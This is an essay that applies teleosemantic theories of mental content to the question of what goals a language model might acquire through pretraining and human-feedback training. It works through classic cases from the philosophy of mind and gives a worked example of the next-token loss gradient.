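# What a language model's goals are about, if selection in training fixes their content

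## What does it mean for selection history to fix what a state is about?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain what mental states are about. A belief that spring is coming is about spring and a desire for chocolate is about chocolate, but philosophers have long found it hard to say why, since a brain state seems to be just some cells firing. Teleosemanticists explain what a state is about by its function. On their view, a state is about whatever selection favoured it for dealing with, much as a heart's function is to pump blood because selection favoured hearts for pumping it. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed the best-known versions from 1984 onwards, with animals and people in mind.

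Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have a formative history, which is their training. In training, a procedure adjusts the network many times according to how well its output scores. If this leaves the network with something like goals, teleosemantics gives us a way to ask what they are goals for. The answer is not obvious, because the scores depend on text and on what people think of it.

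### Content and error

In philosophy, a state's *content* is what the state is about. The content of a belief is the condition that would make it true, and the content of a goal is the condition that would satisfy it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates two questions for any theory of content: why a state has content at all, and why it has this content rather than some other. Philosophers have worked mostly on the second question, but both are open for language models.

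Any decent answer has to allow for misrepresentation, where a state has a content that the facts fail to match. This requirement is hard to meet, and the simplest theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it, fails to meet it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and forms the belief she usually forms on seeing cats. We want to say that she has made a mistake. But a fox caused the belief, so on this theory its content was "a cat or a small fox" all along, and the belief is true. The same reasoning turns every other apparent error into a true belief.

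Appealing to correlations instead of causes does not help. Joan's state is a fairly reliable sign of cats, but it is an even more reliable sign of cats-or-small-foxes, because that wider condition also covers some of the state's errors. Choosing the condition that best correlates with a state therefore tends to favor conditions that count its errors as correct. Fred Dretske, who based a theory of knowledge on information, faced a strict form of this problem. He defined indication so that a state indicates a fact only if the fact obtains, which means that no state can indicate falsely. He concluded in 1986 that a representation must be a state with the *function* of indicating something, since things can fail to perform their functions.

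### Selected effects

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Doctors find the noise useful, but only the pumping explains why hearts exist. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the noise was a by-product. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes pumping as what the heart is there for, in a sense of "there for" that comes from natural selection. The *selected-effect function* (or etiological function) of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait persisted or spread. In 1991, Karen Neander gave a tighter definition for physiology, on which an organ's function is the effect of that type of organ that contributed to the ancestors' inclusive fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes, including through relatives) and so caused selection to favour the genotype behind the organ.

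A part can keep its selected function after losing the ability to perform it. A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can no longer secrete any, which is why we can call it damaged rather than just different. Saying that the gland is supposed to secrete melatonin describes its history and implies neither approval nor a moral "ought". Some philosophers prefer an account that goes back to Robert Cummins, in which a part's function is its contribution to some larger activity we want to explain, whatever the part's history. Defenders of the selected-effects account reply that Cummins's account, taken alone, has trouble saying what a malfunction is. That would be a serious problem for a theory of content that relies on malfunction to explain how error is possible.

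Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), used a child's toy to distinguish selection *of* from selection *for*. The toy is a closed container with several levels, and the holes in each level are smaller than the holes in the one above. Balls of several sizes start at the top, and shaking the container lets the small ones fall through. All the balls of a given size share a colour, and the smallest are green, so only green balls reach the bottom. There was selection *of* green balls but selection *for* smallness, because size got the balls through the holes and colour had no effect. If the small balls were painted red, red balls would reach the bottom instead. Outputs that score well in training will likewise share many properties, but training selected for only the properties that caused the score.

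Selection can work through learning as well as through genes. Papineau allows learning as a source of functions, and Dretske allows conditioning. Nicholas Shea, in a 2018 book on representation in cognitive science, uses *stabilisation* to mean a process that keeps a disposition in place because of what the disposition brings about. Natural selection and learning from feedback both do this, and a disposition can also stabilise itself by helping its owner to survive. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies the idea to machine learning and uses a model's training to determine what counts as success for the model. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also argue that training meets the teleosemantic demand for selection, although whether gradient descent is selection in the required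 sense is disputed.

### Producer, consumer and frog

Hearts and glands have functions but are not about anything. Millikan's account of how a function can give rise to content starts with a representation that stands between a *producer*, which makes it, and a *consumer*, which responds to it. Natural selection or learning must have fitted the two to each other. For example, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and nearby beavers dive for cover. The slapping beaver is the producer and the divers are the consumers. Inside a single animal, the producer might be a sensory system and the consumer a motor system.

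The content of a state depends on what its past consumers achieved that explains why such consumers are still around. The content is whatever had to be true of the world, on those past occasions, for the consumers' response to achieve this in the way it historically did. Beavers that dived at a splash escaped from danger, and for diving to achieve this, there had to be danger nearby at the time, so the splash's content is that danger is nearby. Millikan writes "Normal" with a capital for the historical way of succeeding, which need not be usual. Hardly any sperm ever meet an egg, but meeting one is a Normal condition for a sperm to do its job.

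Signals also come in families, with a rule that maps each signal onto its own condition. A splash at one place and time maps onto danger at that place and time. Honeybees have a richer rule, which maps the direction and length of a bee's waggle run onto the direction and distance of nectar. Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, applies the same reasoning to vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake respectively, because those are the predators that each response helps the monkey survive.

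The standard test case is a frog. When something small, dark and moving crosses the frog's field of view, its visual system produces a signal, and a prey-catching system responds by darting out the tongue. Here the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is the consumer. Prey-catching systems persisted because they got food into frogs, and the signal contributed to this only when food was present. On Millikan's account, then, the signal's content is that there is frog food here now.

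Suppose an experimenter flicks a black pellet past the frog. The pellet causes the same signal a fly would, and the frog shoots out its tongue. Nothing inside the frog has broken, but the signal is false because its content is frog food, which the pellet is not. On the simple causal theory, the content would include pellets because they cause the signal. On the selection account it doesn't, because pellets don't help explain why frogs have prey-catching systems. The signal doesn't have to be reliable either. It only has to have matched the presence of food often enough in the past for the consumer to benefit, so an alarm that is usually false can still mean danger.

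Successful feeding also required other conditions, such as oxygen and roughly normal gravity. One way to keep these out of the content is to count only conditions specific to the signal, which excludes oxygen because it is present whether or not the frog is signalling. It is harder to agree on which specific condition to choose. Neander holds that the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving, and teleosemanticists have rival rules for settling such cases.

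If selection history fixes content, two physically identical systems can differ in what their states are about. The usual example is Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a living man that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so on a strict selected-effects view its states have no functions and no content, although it walks and talks exactly as the man does. Similarly, if a random-number generator happened to produce the exact weights of a trained language model, a strict teleosemanticist would have to say that the copy's states were about nothing, even though it gave all the same answers. Some people think this refutes the theory. A teleosemanticist can reply that the theory concerns the underlying nature of content, and that everyday intuition is no better a guide to that than to the chemistry of water.

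### Goals as directive states

The frog's signal, as described so far, is *descriptive*, meaning that it is supposed to match how things are. A desire or an intention is *directive*, meaning that things are supposed to come to match it. If my fridge is empty, my belief that it is full is wrong, but there is nothing wrong with my wanting it to be full, and I should fill the fridge rather than change the desire. Millikan also recognises states that are both descriptive and directive. Goals are directive, and a goal's *target* is the state of affairs it is supposed to bring about.

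For a directive state the historical question has to be about results. Papineau identifies the content of a desire with the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. By this he means that some past process of selection favoured the ability to form the desire because the desire had that effect. The process may have been natural selection, or it may have been learning, in which case the effect was something that rewarded the individual. A desire for food is a desire for food because getting food is what kept it going. (It had further effects too, such as nourishment and offspring, and choosing among them takes an extra rule.)

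Critics have pointed to desires that this view seems to get wrong. Someone may want to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, a desire that almost certainly has no selection history. People also want sunny weather, but that desire has never caused sunny weather. Papineau could answer that selection gives basic desires and beliefs their content, that the concepts inside them acquire content as a result, and that people then freely recombine those concepts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this reply still needs to be worked out in detail. Another reply could use Millikan's notion of a derived function, which an item can get from the device that produced it, even if the item is new (Millikan 1989, *In Defense of Proper Functions*).

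The difficulty about novel desires arises in practice for language models, because users give them instructions that no one has written before. Most of the short-lived aims that result will be novel too, like the desire in the example of the iPhone under the magnolia. Selection history bears more directly on standing dispositions, which training reinforced over many thousands of adjustments. It bears on short-lived aims only through the mechanisms that form them.

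### What would count as a goal inside a network

Here, a goal is an internal state that steers a system's outputs toward some outcome. Behaviour that looks purposeful does not show that a system has such a state. People say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm without having any opinion about how it works inside. Ward (2026) argues that talk of directive representations is worthwhile when it helps to explain how a system reaches a particular outcome despite varying internal or external conditions. This suggests testing a network by finding the state, changing the circumstances, and checking whether the network still reaches the same outcome by a different route.

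Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, ran something close to this test on Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a programming model. They looked for a state that forms before the action, that the model can carry out by different means, and that lasts while the action is under way, criteria they drew from Michael Bratman's philosophy of planning. Their prompts asked for short programs with two to four sub-tasks, such as counting the capital letters in a list of words and then checking the list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the current position, whose combined output appeared to encode the next sub-task. Three tokens (words or word fragments) before the model began the relevant code, the team could use that output to describe the coming sub-task correctly about nine times in ten. They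 also copied the encoding from that point into a half-written C++ program, where the model then carried out the same operation in roughly 87% of cases, using quite different code.

So at least one network has states that come before an action, cause it and leave the means open. It is less clear how close these states come to being goals in the full sense. The sub-tasks were given in the prompt, and the model seems to look them up repeatedly instead of maintaining a single state. When the researchers changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to the substituted sub-task about 94% of the time. Sen Sharma and colleagues grant that the encoding is not a goal if a goal must be a single persistent state, but say it qualifies on accounts that require only an explicit representation whenever the goal is active. They also report that models of this size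 do not robustly keep to a sub-goal when they meet unexpected obstacles, which is a real weakness on Ward's view. A sub-task that the model reads from a prompt also differs from a standing goal that training has built in.

Finding out whether a given model has standing goals thus takes experiments, because no theory of content can settle the question. If we found such a goal, we could use teleosemantics to work out what it was about. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations in language models is strong, but they leave open whether the models have the robust dispositions to act that belief and desire require.

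A state can have content without consciousness or understanding. A beaver's splash has content on Millikan's account, though nobody thinks a splash is conscious. John Searle insisted that a state can be about something only if its owner could in principle become aware of it. Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, calls this dogmatic and asks why a relation that resembled ordinary aboutness in every other respect should not count. Understanding is a separate question. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a continuing split between those who credit the models' performance to human-like capacities and those who attribute it to shallow pattern matching. People on either side can hold that some states inside the models have content.

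### What training rewards

*Pretraining* comes first. Developers collect a vast amount of existing text and divide it into tokens, so that "statistical" might become "stat" and "istical". The network receives a stretch of this text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", for example, it should give a high probability to "way". The training procedure then computes a penalty, the *next-token loss*, which is large if the network gave the actual next token a low probability. A method called gradient descent works out which small changes to the network's weights, its internal numbers, would have reduced the penalty, and makes them. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any passage plausibly. As Williams points out, the penalty does not directly depend on truth, so if the most likely continuation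 of a sentence is false, the procedure cannot detect this.

A network that only continues text is poor at conversation, so developers usually train it further. A common method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, sometimes with instructions to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict how human raters would score a response to a given prompt. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and the training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

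We can now ask Papineau's question about results for each procedure in turn. If pretraining favoured some goal in a network, it did so because having that goal lowered the next-token loss, which depends only on recorded text. The natural candidate for the goal's target is then a property of text, such as that the passage continues as its writer would have continued it. Such a target is *text-directed*. Several philosophers have said something similar about pretrained models, if not about goals in particular. Williams takes a purely pretrained model's task to be producing probable continuations. Grindrod reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) that Patrick Butlin doubted that a model's outputs could mean anything, because he took its task to lie wholly within language. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) agree that next-token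 prediction is a model's "proximate" function, but they distinguish it from "ultimate" functions that the model might serve by predicting.

If RLHF favoured a goal, it did so because people liked the results, or because the reward model predicted that they would. By the same reasoning, the target is a state of those people, such as their approval or their belief that an answer is good, which makes it *rater-directed*. Williams argues, however, that raters mark an answer down *because* it is false or out of place, so the facts help to cause the training signal, and a model can acquire the task of giving answers that track the truth. If he is right, some targets may be *world-directed*, meaning they lie outside both the text and the people who judge it. The hypothesis under examination holds instead that pretraining yields text-directed targets and that human ratings yield rater-directed ones.

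## Which of a goal's many effects is the goal about?

A craving for sugar leads to a chain of effects. Someone with the craving eats a ripe fig, which tastes sweet, puts sugar into the blood, gives the body energy, and makes the eater slightly more likely to survive and have children. Such cravings had the same effects in our ancestors, and nearly all of these effects helped the cravings spread. So if a desire is for the effect that selection favoured it for, the craving could be for calories or children as much as for something sweet.

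It would be odd to say that a craving for a fig is about having children. A man who eats the fig and later learns that he is infertile doesn't discover that his craving went unsatisfied. A teleosemanticist therefore needs a rule that picks out one of the craving's many effects. The rule has to rely on facts about selection and function, because a theory of what a desire is for can't assume the answer.

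Karen Neander illustrates the problem with a non-mental trait, in an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells. In a population of antelopes, selection favours haemoglobin with an altered shape that lets the blood take up more oxygen. The antelopes can then move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better-fed antelopes resist disease, escape predators and attract mates. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects, and a biologist can say without difficulty that its function has several stages. A desire for something sweet, however, is satisfied at one particular stage.

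In *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Kingsbury uses an example of Papineau's to raise a further difficulty. Someone eating chocolate wants the sweet taste, but the sugar is what gives them energy, so the taste seems to be a side effect rather than a link in the chain. Where our ancestors lived, everything sweet contained sugar. A rule for desires therefore has to settle both how far along the chain the target lies and which property of the event at that point counts.

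Philosophers have proposed many solutions to problems like these, mostly for perception. Marc Artiga's *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* lists more than a dozen and reports a consensus that none of them is convincing. Desires have had less attention. Ward complains that the literature has relied on examples of states about what the world is like, and has neglected states meant to change it.

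### Papineau: desires first, then beliefs

Papineau set out his theory in the 1987 book *Reality and Representation*. In *Naturalistic representation*, a review of the book, Devitt (1991) classifies the theory as teleological because it appeals to purposes and explains them causally, in Darwinian terms. Papineau gave a fuller version in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, a chapter of his *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993).

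The chapter starts from the view that a desire is an inner cause of behaviour, which leaves out what the desire is for. We can't fix this by including all the desire's outward effects, because some are unintended. My desire for ice cream is for ice cream alone, even if it regularly gives me a stomach ache. Papineau includes only the effect that the desire has the biological purpose of producing.

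Beliefs are different because they have no results of their own. Someone who believes there is ice cream in the fridge might go to the kitchen, or might stay away because they are on a diet. Papineau therefore defines a belief's truth condition in terms of desire, as the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them, assuming the other beliefs involved are true. If you go to the fridge because you want ice cream, you believe there is ice cream in it, even if you are remembering a tub you finished last week.

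Frank Ramsey linked truth to successful action in 1927. Papineau argues that this link alone can't fix the content of both beliefs and desires. Suppose we reinterpret all of a woman's thoughts about coffee as thoughts about tea, in both her beliefs and her desires. She now counts as wanting tea and believing that there is tea in her mug. She will still get what she wants if her belief is true, so the link gives us no reason to prefer the original interpretation. Something else has to fix the content of her desires, and for Papineau that is selection. If we were wrong about what a desire is for, we would then also be wrong about the content of related beliefs. For example, if the craving for sugar were really for calories, the belief that sends someone to the biscuit tin would be about calories too.

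One objection to this account is that selection sometimes favours false beliefs. It may have given people a tendency to believe, before an unavoidable fight, that they won't be hurt, because people who believe this don't flinch. Papineau accepts the example but argues that only a belief's normal purpose, satisfying desires, fixes its content. He treats stopping people from flinching as a special purpose that a few beliefs also have. He illustrates the difference with a character called Cuthbert Coward, who would much rather stay unhurt than win. If Cuthbert comes to believe he is safe and joins the battle, the belief may help him pass on his genes, but he doesn't get what he most wants.

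So the theory needs definite contents for desires. Papineau, in *Is Representation Rife?*, calls the series of useful effects a "concertina" of functions and borrows from Neander a way of choosing among them. One function of the lungs is to get oxygen to the muscles, but if the muscles lack oxygen, the heart may be at fault. If the blood in the lungs isn't picking up oxygen, the lungs themselves are malfunctioning, so oxygenating the blood is the function *peculiar* to lungs. In the same way, a desire for sex has the functions of producing sexual activity, conception and healthy offspring. A failure to conceive may be the fault of the reproductive organs, but Papineau holds that an absence of sexual activity implies that the desire itself has failed to do its part, so the desire is for sex and not for children.

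I think this works better for lungs than for desires. People with healthy desires for sex can go without it because they find no willing partner or misjudge who is willing. Neander defines a part's peculiar function as its most *immediate* effect, at the level of analysis where the part is a single unit. This may not help, because the most immediate effect of a desire is presumably to tip a decision, which comes before sex or eating. The definition was meant to stop us from counting offspring as the desire's content, but it may lead us to count muscle movements instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls it controversial whether Papineau's proposal fully succeeds. Peter Schulte's *Naturalizing the content of desire* (2019) goes further and calls the standard approach to desire "deeply problematic".

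Papineau has a good explanation of why creatures shaped by selection for offspring should desire other things. Most of our ancestors could not have worked out the best way to have many descendants. Food, warmth and sex were easier to aim at and went along with reproductive success reasonably well. People are clearly not "super-rational" beings who want only to pass on their genes and treat everything else as a means, since they carry on eating chocolate after they learn that it only makes them fat. This is strong evidence that we desire things like food for themselves. However, it is evidence from how people behave now, and a selected-effects theory has to derive the same answer from the history of selection.

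### Millikan: what the users of a desire are for

Philosophers also call directive content *imperative*, as opposed to *indicative* content, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* traces the distinction to Millikan's 1984 book. Her account of imperatives uses the same producers, consumers and mapping rules as her account of signals, except that the consumer of an imperative has the function of *making* the world match it.

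A honeybee's dance maps onto both where the nectar is and what the watching bee is meant to do, which is to fly there and find it. A mechanism inside the watching bee has the function of turning the dance into that flight. The mapping rule covers every possible dance, so even dances that no bee has performed have a content. Millikan can treat novel desires the same way, along with desires that never help to satisfy themselves, such as wanting the rain to stop.

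The consumers of a human desire are the mechanisms that draw inferences and cause behaviour. Kingsbury uses this to solve the sugar problem. The digestive system benefits when a craving leads to sugar, but it doesn't use the craving as a representation. The mechanisms that do use it combine it with beliefs about what is sweet and where to find it, which leads the person to open the drawer with the chocolate in it. Kingsbury concludes that the craving is for something sweet. If it leads someone to eat sugarless candy, the craving is satisfied and has worked as it should. The problem is in the environment, where sweetness no longer reliably comes with sugar.

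Jerry Fodor suspected that Millikan reaches such results only by having "sneaked a look at the intentional object of the want". Kingsbury answers that the function of a desire is to bring about some state of affairs, whatever we call it, and that looking at what the desire is for is just the easiest way to find out which one. This makes the definition non-circular, but it doesn't make the state of affairs any easier to identify independently. For a language model, we also can't rely on everyday knowledge of what the system wants, because we have none.

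Millikan's verdict on another case is also hard to reconcile with Kingsbury's answer. Paul Pietroski imagined a species called the kimu, who are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers are away from them. Pietroski thinks it obvious that these kimu want to see red. They would eagerly run towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf. A kimu might never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one.

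Millikan accepts that on her theory the kimu's state means something like "fewer snorf this way" and not "red". The trait spread because it kept the kimu safe, and redness only triggered the state. Carolyn Price agrees, partly because she thinks avoiding predators is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing something red, though one could reply that wanting to see red is reason enough. But sugar is related to sweetness much as safety is related to redness. If the benefit determines what the kimu's state is about, it is hard to see why it shouldn't also determine what our craving is about, and then the craving is for sugar after all. The two verdicts don't strictly contradict each other, since Millikan's is about a perceptual state and Kingsbury's is about a desire that works together with beliefs about sweetness. Still, the answer depends heavily on how we describe what the consumers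 did that got them selected.

### Dretske and Shea: reinforcement and robust outcomes

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske treats a desire as a state that makes an outcome reinforcing. While an animal is hungry, getting food makes it more likely to repeat what it just did, and the hunger is a desire for food because food is what has this effect. The idea seems especially suited to a system shaped by rewards.

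What the craving is for depends on physiology. If the sweet taste strengthens the habit of reaching for the biscuit tin, the craving is for sweetness, and sweet-tasting sugarless biscuits would satisfy it. If the energy that arrives later strengthens the habit, the craving is for a later effect of eating the biscuit. An experimenter could therefore apply Dretske's rule by supplying the taste and the energy separately and seeing which changes the habit.

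Papineau objects in *The Teleological Theory of Representation* that satisfying a desire often doesn't reinforce the means. He has bought chocolate at the corner shop many times and still has no wish to visit the shop for its own sake. In his view, reinforcement is a fairly primitive way of producing useful behaviour, and a creature that can work out that the shop sells chocolate has less need of it. The objection is serious if the theory is meant to cover everything people want, because much of what we do comes from thinking. It matters less for desires that learning produced, such as the desire of a pigeon that presses a bar to get food.

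In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea mainly discusses "subpersonal" representations, which scientists ascribe to parts of a brain and not to a whole person. He begins with outcomes, which may be movements or their further consequences. An outcome can ground content if the system produces it *robustly*, that is, in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet this condition, but one that also closes them when the light changes just about does. In the central cases, the outcome must also persist because of stabilisation. The system must also produce it through internal states that are usefully related to the surroundings, for example by carrying information about them. A directive state would be one of these internal states.

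Under these conditions, what the craving is about depends on the process that stabilised it. Eating sweet food is a robust outcome, because people reach it by picking figs, robbing beehives and going to shops. So is sugar in the blood, which has mostly come by the same routes. Natural selection kept the craving because sugar feeds people, while learning in one person's lifetime may keep a taste for a particular sweet because of how it tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Shea's way of fixing content is close enough to Millikan's and Papineau's that he may inherit some of their problems, and the choice among links looks like one of them.

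### Neander on near and far causes

Neander's theory of content covers only perception and is separate from the rule about malfunction that Papineau borrowed. On her theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to. Selection can favour only responses that a system was able to make, and a frog's eye can't respond to how nutritious a thing is. Neander therefore says that the frog's signal represents something small, dark and moving, whereas Millikan says it represents frog food. For the same reason, the kimu's state represents red on Neander's theory.

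Neander's contents are nearer to the senses than Millikan's, but other candidates are nearer still. Light reaching the eye and activity in the retina also cause the frog's signal. Dretske had met the same difficulty with marine bacteria that die in the presence of oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen. We could equally well say that the magnets are for indicating the safe mud or for indicating north. Neander chooses between such candidates by asking which response was the means to the other. Selection favoured the frog's response to the light because it was a way of responding to the moving thing, and not the other way round, so the signal is about the moving thing.

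To apply this rule to a goal, we would have to run it forwards, from the state to its effects. Selection favoured eating sweet things as a way of getting sugar, getting sugar as a way of getting energy, and getting energy as a way of surviving and having offspring. In this direction, the rule follows the chain all the way to having offspring. In perception, the limits of what the senses can respond to keep the content from being too distant. Effects have no similar limit, because the craving for sweet things did help to cause offspring.

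Neander's preference for nearer contents therefore doesn't carry over to goals as it stands. We could add a limit based on what the system can detect. A person can taste sweetness and will stop looking for food after tasting enough of it, but nobody can sense future grandchildren. This limit is in the spirit of Neander's theory and would give the result most people expect for the craving. But it would be a new claim that needs its own defence, since people want many things they will never be able to detect, such as the welfare of their descendants.

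### Sugar under each rule

Sugarless candy separates the rules most clearly, because it supplies the taste without the sugar.

| Rule | Target of the craving | Would sugarless candy satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|
| No rule: every selected effect counts | Sugar, energy, survival and offspring together | No |
| Papineau: the effect peculiar to the desire | Eating the food | Unclear, because eating sweet food and eating sugar were the same event |
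| Millikan, as Kingsbury reads her | Eating something sweet | Yes |
| Millikan, if the craving is like the kimu's state | Getting sugar | No |
| Dretske: the outcome that reinforces | Sweetness or energy, whichever strengthens the habit | Yes if the taste does the strengthening |
| Shea: the robust, stabilised outcome | Sugar if natural selection kept the craving, perhaps sweetness if learning did | Depends on the process |
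| Neander's rule about means, run forwards | Offspring | No |

Papineau would say that the desire is for something sweet, but his rule narrows its object only to the meal. Every argument that the desire is for sweetness adds a fact about mechanism to the history of what helped our ancestors. Kingsbury adds which systems use the craving and what beliefs they combine it with, and Dretske adds which outcome changes habits. The history of nourishment alone points to sugar and then to its later effects. We should likewise expect that a record of what training rewarded will not settle what a trained network's goal is about unless we also know something about how the network forms and uses that goal.

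### A counterfactual test

The balls in Sober's toy got through because they were small, not because they were green. This distinction suggests a way to find out which of a goal's effects mattered to selection. To test whether selection depended on the later of two neighbouring effects in the chain, we can hold the earlier one fixed and ask whether selection would have gone differently if the later one had been different. We can also keep the later effect and remove the earlier one, to see whether the earlier one mattered apart from what it led to.

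Suppose, using invented numbers, that a craving leads to sweet food half the time, that 90% of sweet foods contain sugar, and that a sugary meal provides ten units of energy. The craving then brings in 0.5 × 0.9 × 10 = 4.5 units on average. If searching for food uses two units, selection will favour the craving. If only 10% of sweet foods contain sugar and nothing else changes, the average return falls to 0.5 units, which is less than the search uses, and selection will work against the craving. If instead all the food keeps its sugar but loses its taste, and people somehow find it just as often, the return is the same as in the first case, or slightly better. On this test, selection was for sugar, and sweetness mattered only as a guide to it.

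The test can rule out side effects that made no difference to selection, but we can't use it alone to identify what a goal is about. We can repeat it at the next link by imagining that people ate the sugar but couldn't absorb it, and again by imagining that they absorbed it but were sterile. Selection would have gone differently each time, so the test alone would lead us all the way to offspring. We also need one of the rules for where to stop. Philosophers who choose an early link and those who choose a later one can then both use the test to check that selection depended on the link they chose.

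A harder problem arises when two properties always occurred together. Suppose that every sweet thing our ancestors ate contained sugar, and everything sugary was sweet. We know from chemistry that the sugar fed them, so the test can still identify which *property* helped. But an ancestor disposed to seek out sweetness would have eaten the same meals, and left the same number of children, as one disposed to seek out sugar. Selection would have favoured both dispositions equally, so the record of successes could not show which one people actually had. Imagining one property removed won't settle it either, if people found sugar *by* its taste. Without the sugar they would have starved, and without the taste they would not have found the sugar, so each removal changes the outcome.

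Philosophers disagree about such cases. Nicholas Agar includes every property that played a causal role, so the content is "small, dark, moving frog food" for the frog and would presumably be something like "sweet, sugary food" for the craving. Manolo Martínez looks for the natural kind that explains why the properties occur together. Karl Bergman thinks we may have to accept that some contents are indeterminate, as we accept that "bald" has no sharp boundary. He argues that this would not be a disaster for teleosemantics and that the indeterminacy need not spread to full beliefs and desires. Papineau is similarly confident about creatures like us because, in a system where beliefs serve many different desires, each desire is aimed at a specific result. In a simpler creature, a state may have one content relative to the system that catches food and another relative to the system that digests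 it.

We could try to settle the matter by separating the links now, for example by offering someone sugarless candy or planting a red flag among the snorf, and watching what happens. This would show what disposition the creature has today. But on a strict selected-effects view, as Millikan's answer about the kimu shows, today's disposition doesn't fix the content. The experiment helps to settle content only if we can also say that selection favoured the disposition we observe because it led to the result we observe the creature pursuing.

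### The chain for a language model

Suppose that training has built some goal into a language model. When people's ratings guide the training, the chain from the goal to whatever keeps the goal in place looks like this:

token → text → reader's belief → rating → reward score → weight update

The goal makes the model more likely to produce a certain *token*. The tokens form a *text*, such as an answer to a medical question. Someone reads the text and forms a *belief*, perhaps that it is accurate and helpful. The reader then gives the answer a *rating*, which leads through the reward model to a *reward score* and then to a *weight update*. The weight update plays roughly the role that offspring play in the chain for sugar, because it affects whether the goal stays in the network.

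In practice, most updates skip the middle of the chain, because the reward model scores the text directly and no person has to read the answer. Pretraining has no reader's verdict at all, and the next-token loss replaces the reward score.

Several of these links can vary separately, so we can apply the test to them. Two raters may form different beliefs about the same answer because only one of them knows that it contains a mistake. A rater may prefer one answer but click on another by mistake. The reward model may give a high score to an answer that people would dislike. Other links are much harder to separate. Once its own training is over, a typical reward model gives the same score every time it receives the same prompt and answer. As long as developers leave it unchanged, the language model's training will never include a case where the same text gets different scores.

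## What does next-token loss select for?

Pretraining has a shorter causal chain than training on human ratings, because no person reads and rates the model's output. The next-token loss also has an exact formula, so we can calculate what each weight update depended on, whereas nobody can calculate what selection for a craving depended on.

### The loss and its gradient

At each position in a text, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, then its probability is

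*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Suppose the recorded text continues with token *r*. The next-token loss, also known as the negative log-likelihood, is

*L* = −log *p*ᵣ

The loss is zero if the network gave the recorded token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training reduces the loss using its gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as each score increases. Substituting the first formula into the second gives *L* = −*z*ᵣ + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ). The derivative of the last term with respect to *z*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ, and the first term contributes −1 for the recorded token only. So the gradient is *p*ᵢ − 1 for the recorded token and *p*ᵢ − 0 for every other token.

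Take the words "The capital of Poland is", and suppose that the recorded text continues with "Warsaw".

| Token | Probability | Gradient on its score |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw (recorded) | 0.7 | 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 |
| Kraków | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0 = +0.2 |
| All others together | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0 = +0.1 |

The loss is −log 0.7, or about 0.36 using natural logarithms. Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient, so the score for "Warsaw" goes up and the others go down. If we could adjust the scores directly, treated the other tokens as one and used a step size of 1, the probability of "Warsaw" would rise to 0.79, that of "Kraków" would fall to 0.14, and the loss would drop to 0.24. In a real network the scores depend on billions of weights. The procedure works backwards from the differences in the table to calculate how each weight contributed, then changes all the weights slightly.

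Suppose that in the training text, "The capital of Poland is" is followed by "Warsaw" in 90% of cases and "Kraków" in 10%, because some writers are mistaken or are writing fiction. The average gradient is zero when the network's probabilities equal these frequencies, and the average loss is then about 0.33. A network that put 0.99 on "Warsaw" would have a higher average loss, about 0.47, even though it gave the correct answer a higher probability. The loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often people write each word, including by mistake.

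### Moving the capital

Williams uses the Polish capital to separate two descriptions of what a model is doing. He supposes that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but for a while few people hear about it and most still finish sentences about the capital with "Warsaw". Without retraining, a model also keeps answering "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to give the most likely continuation. Williams thinks that training history determines which description is correct, and that a purely pretrained model's task is to give the most likely continuation.

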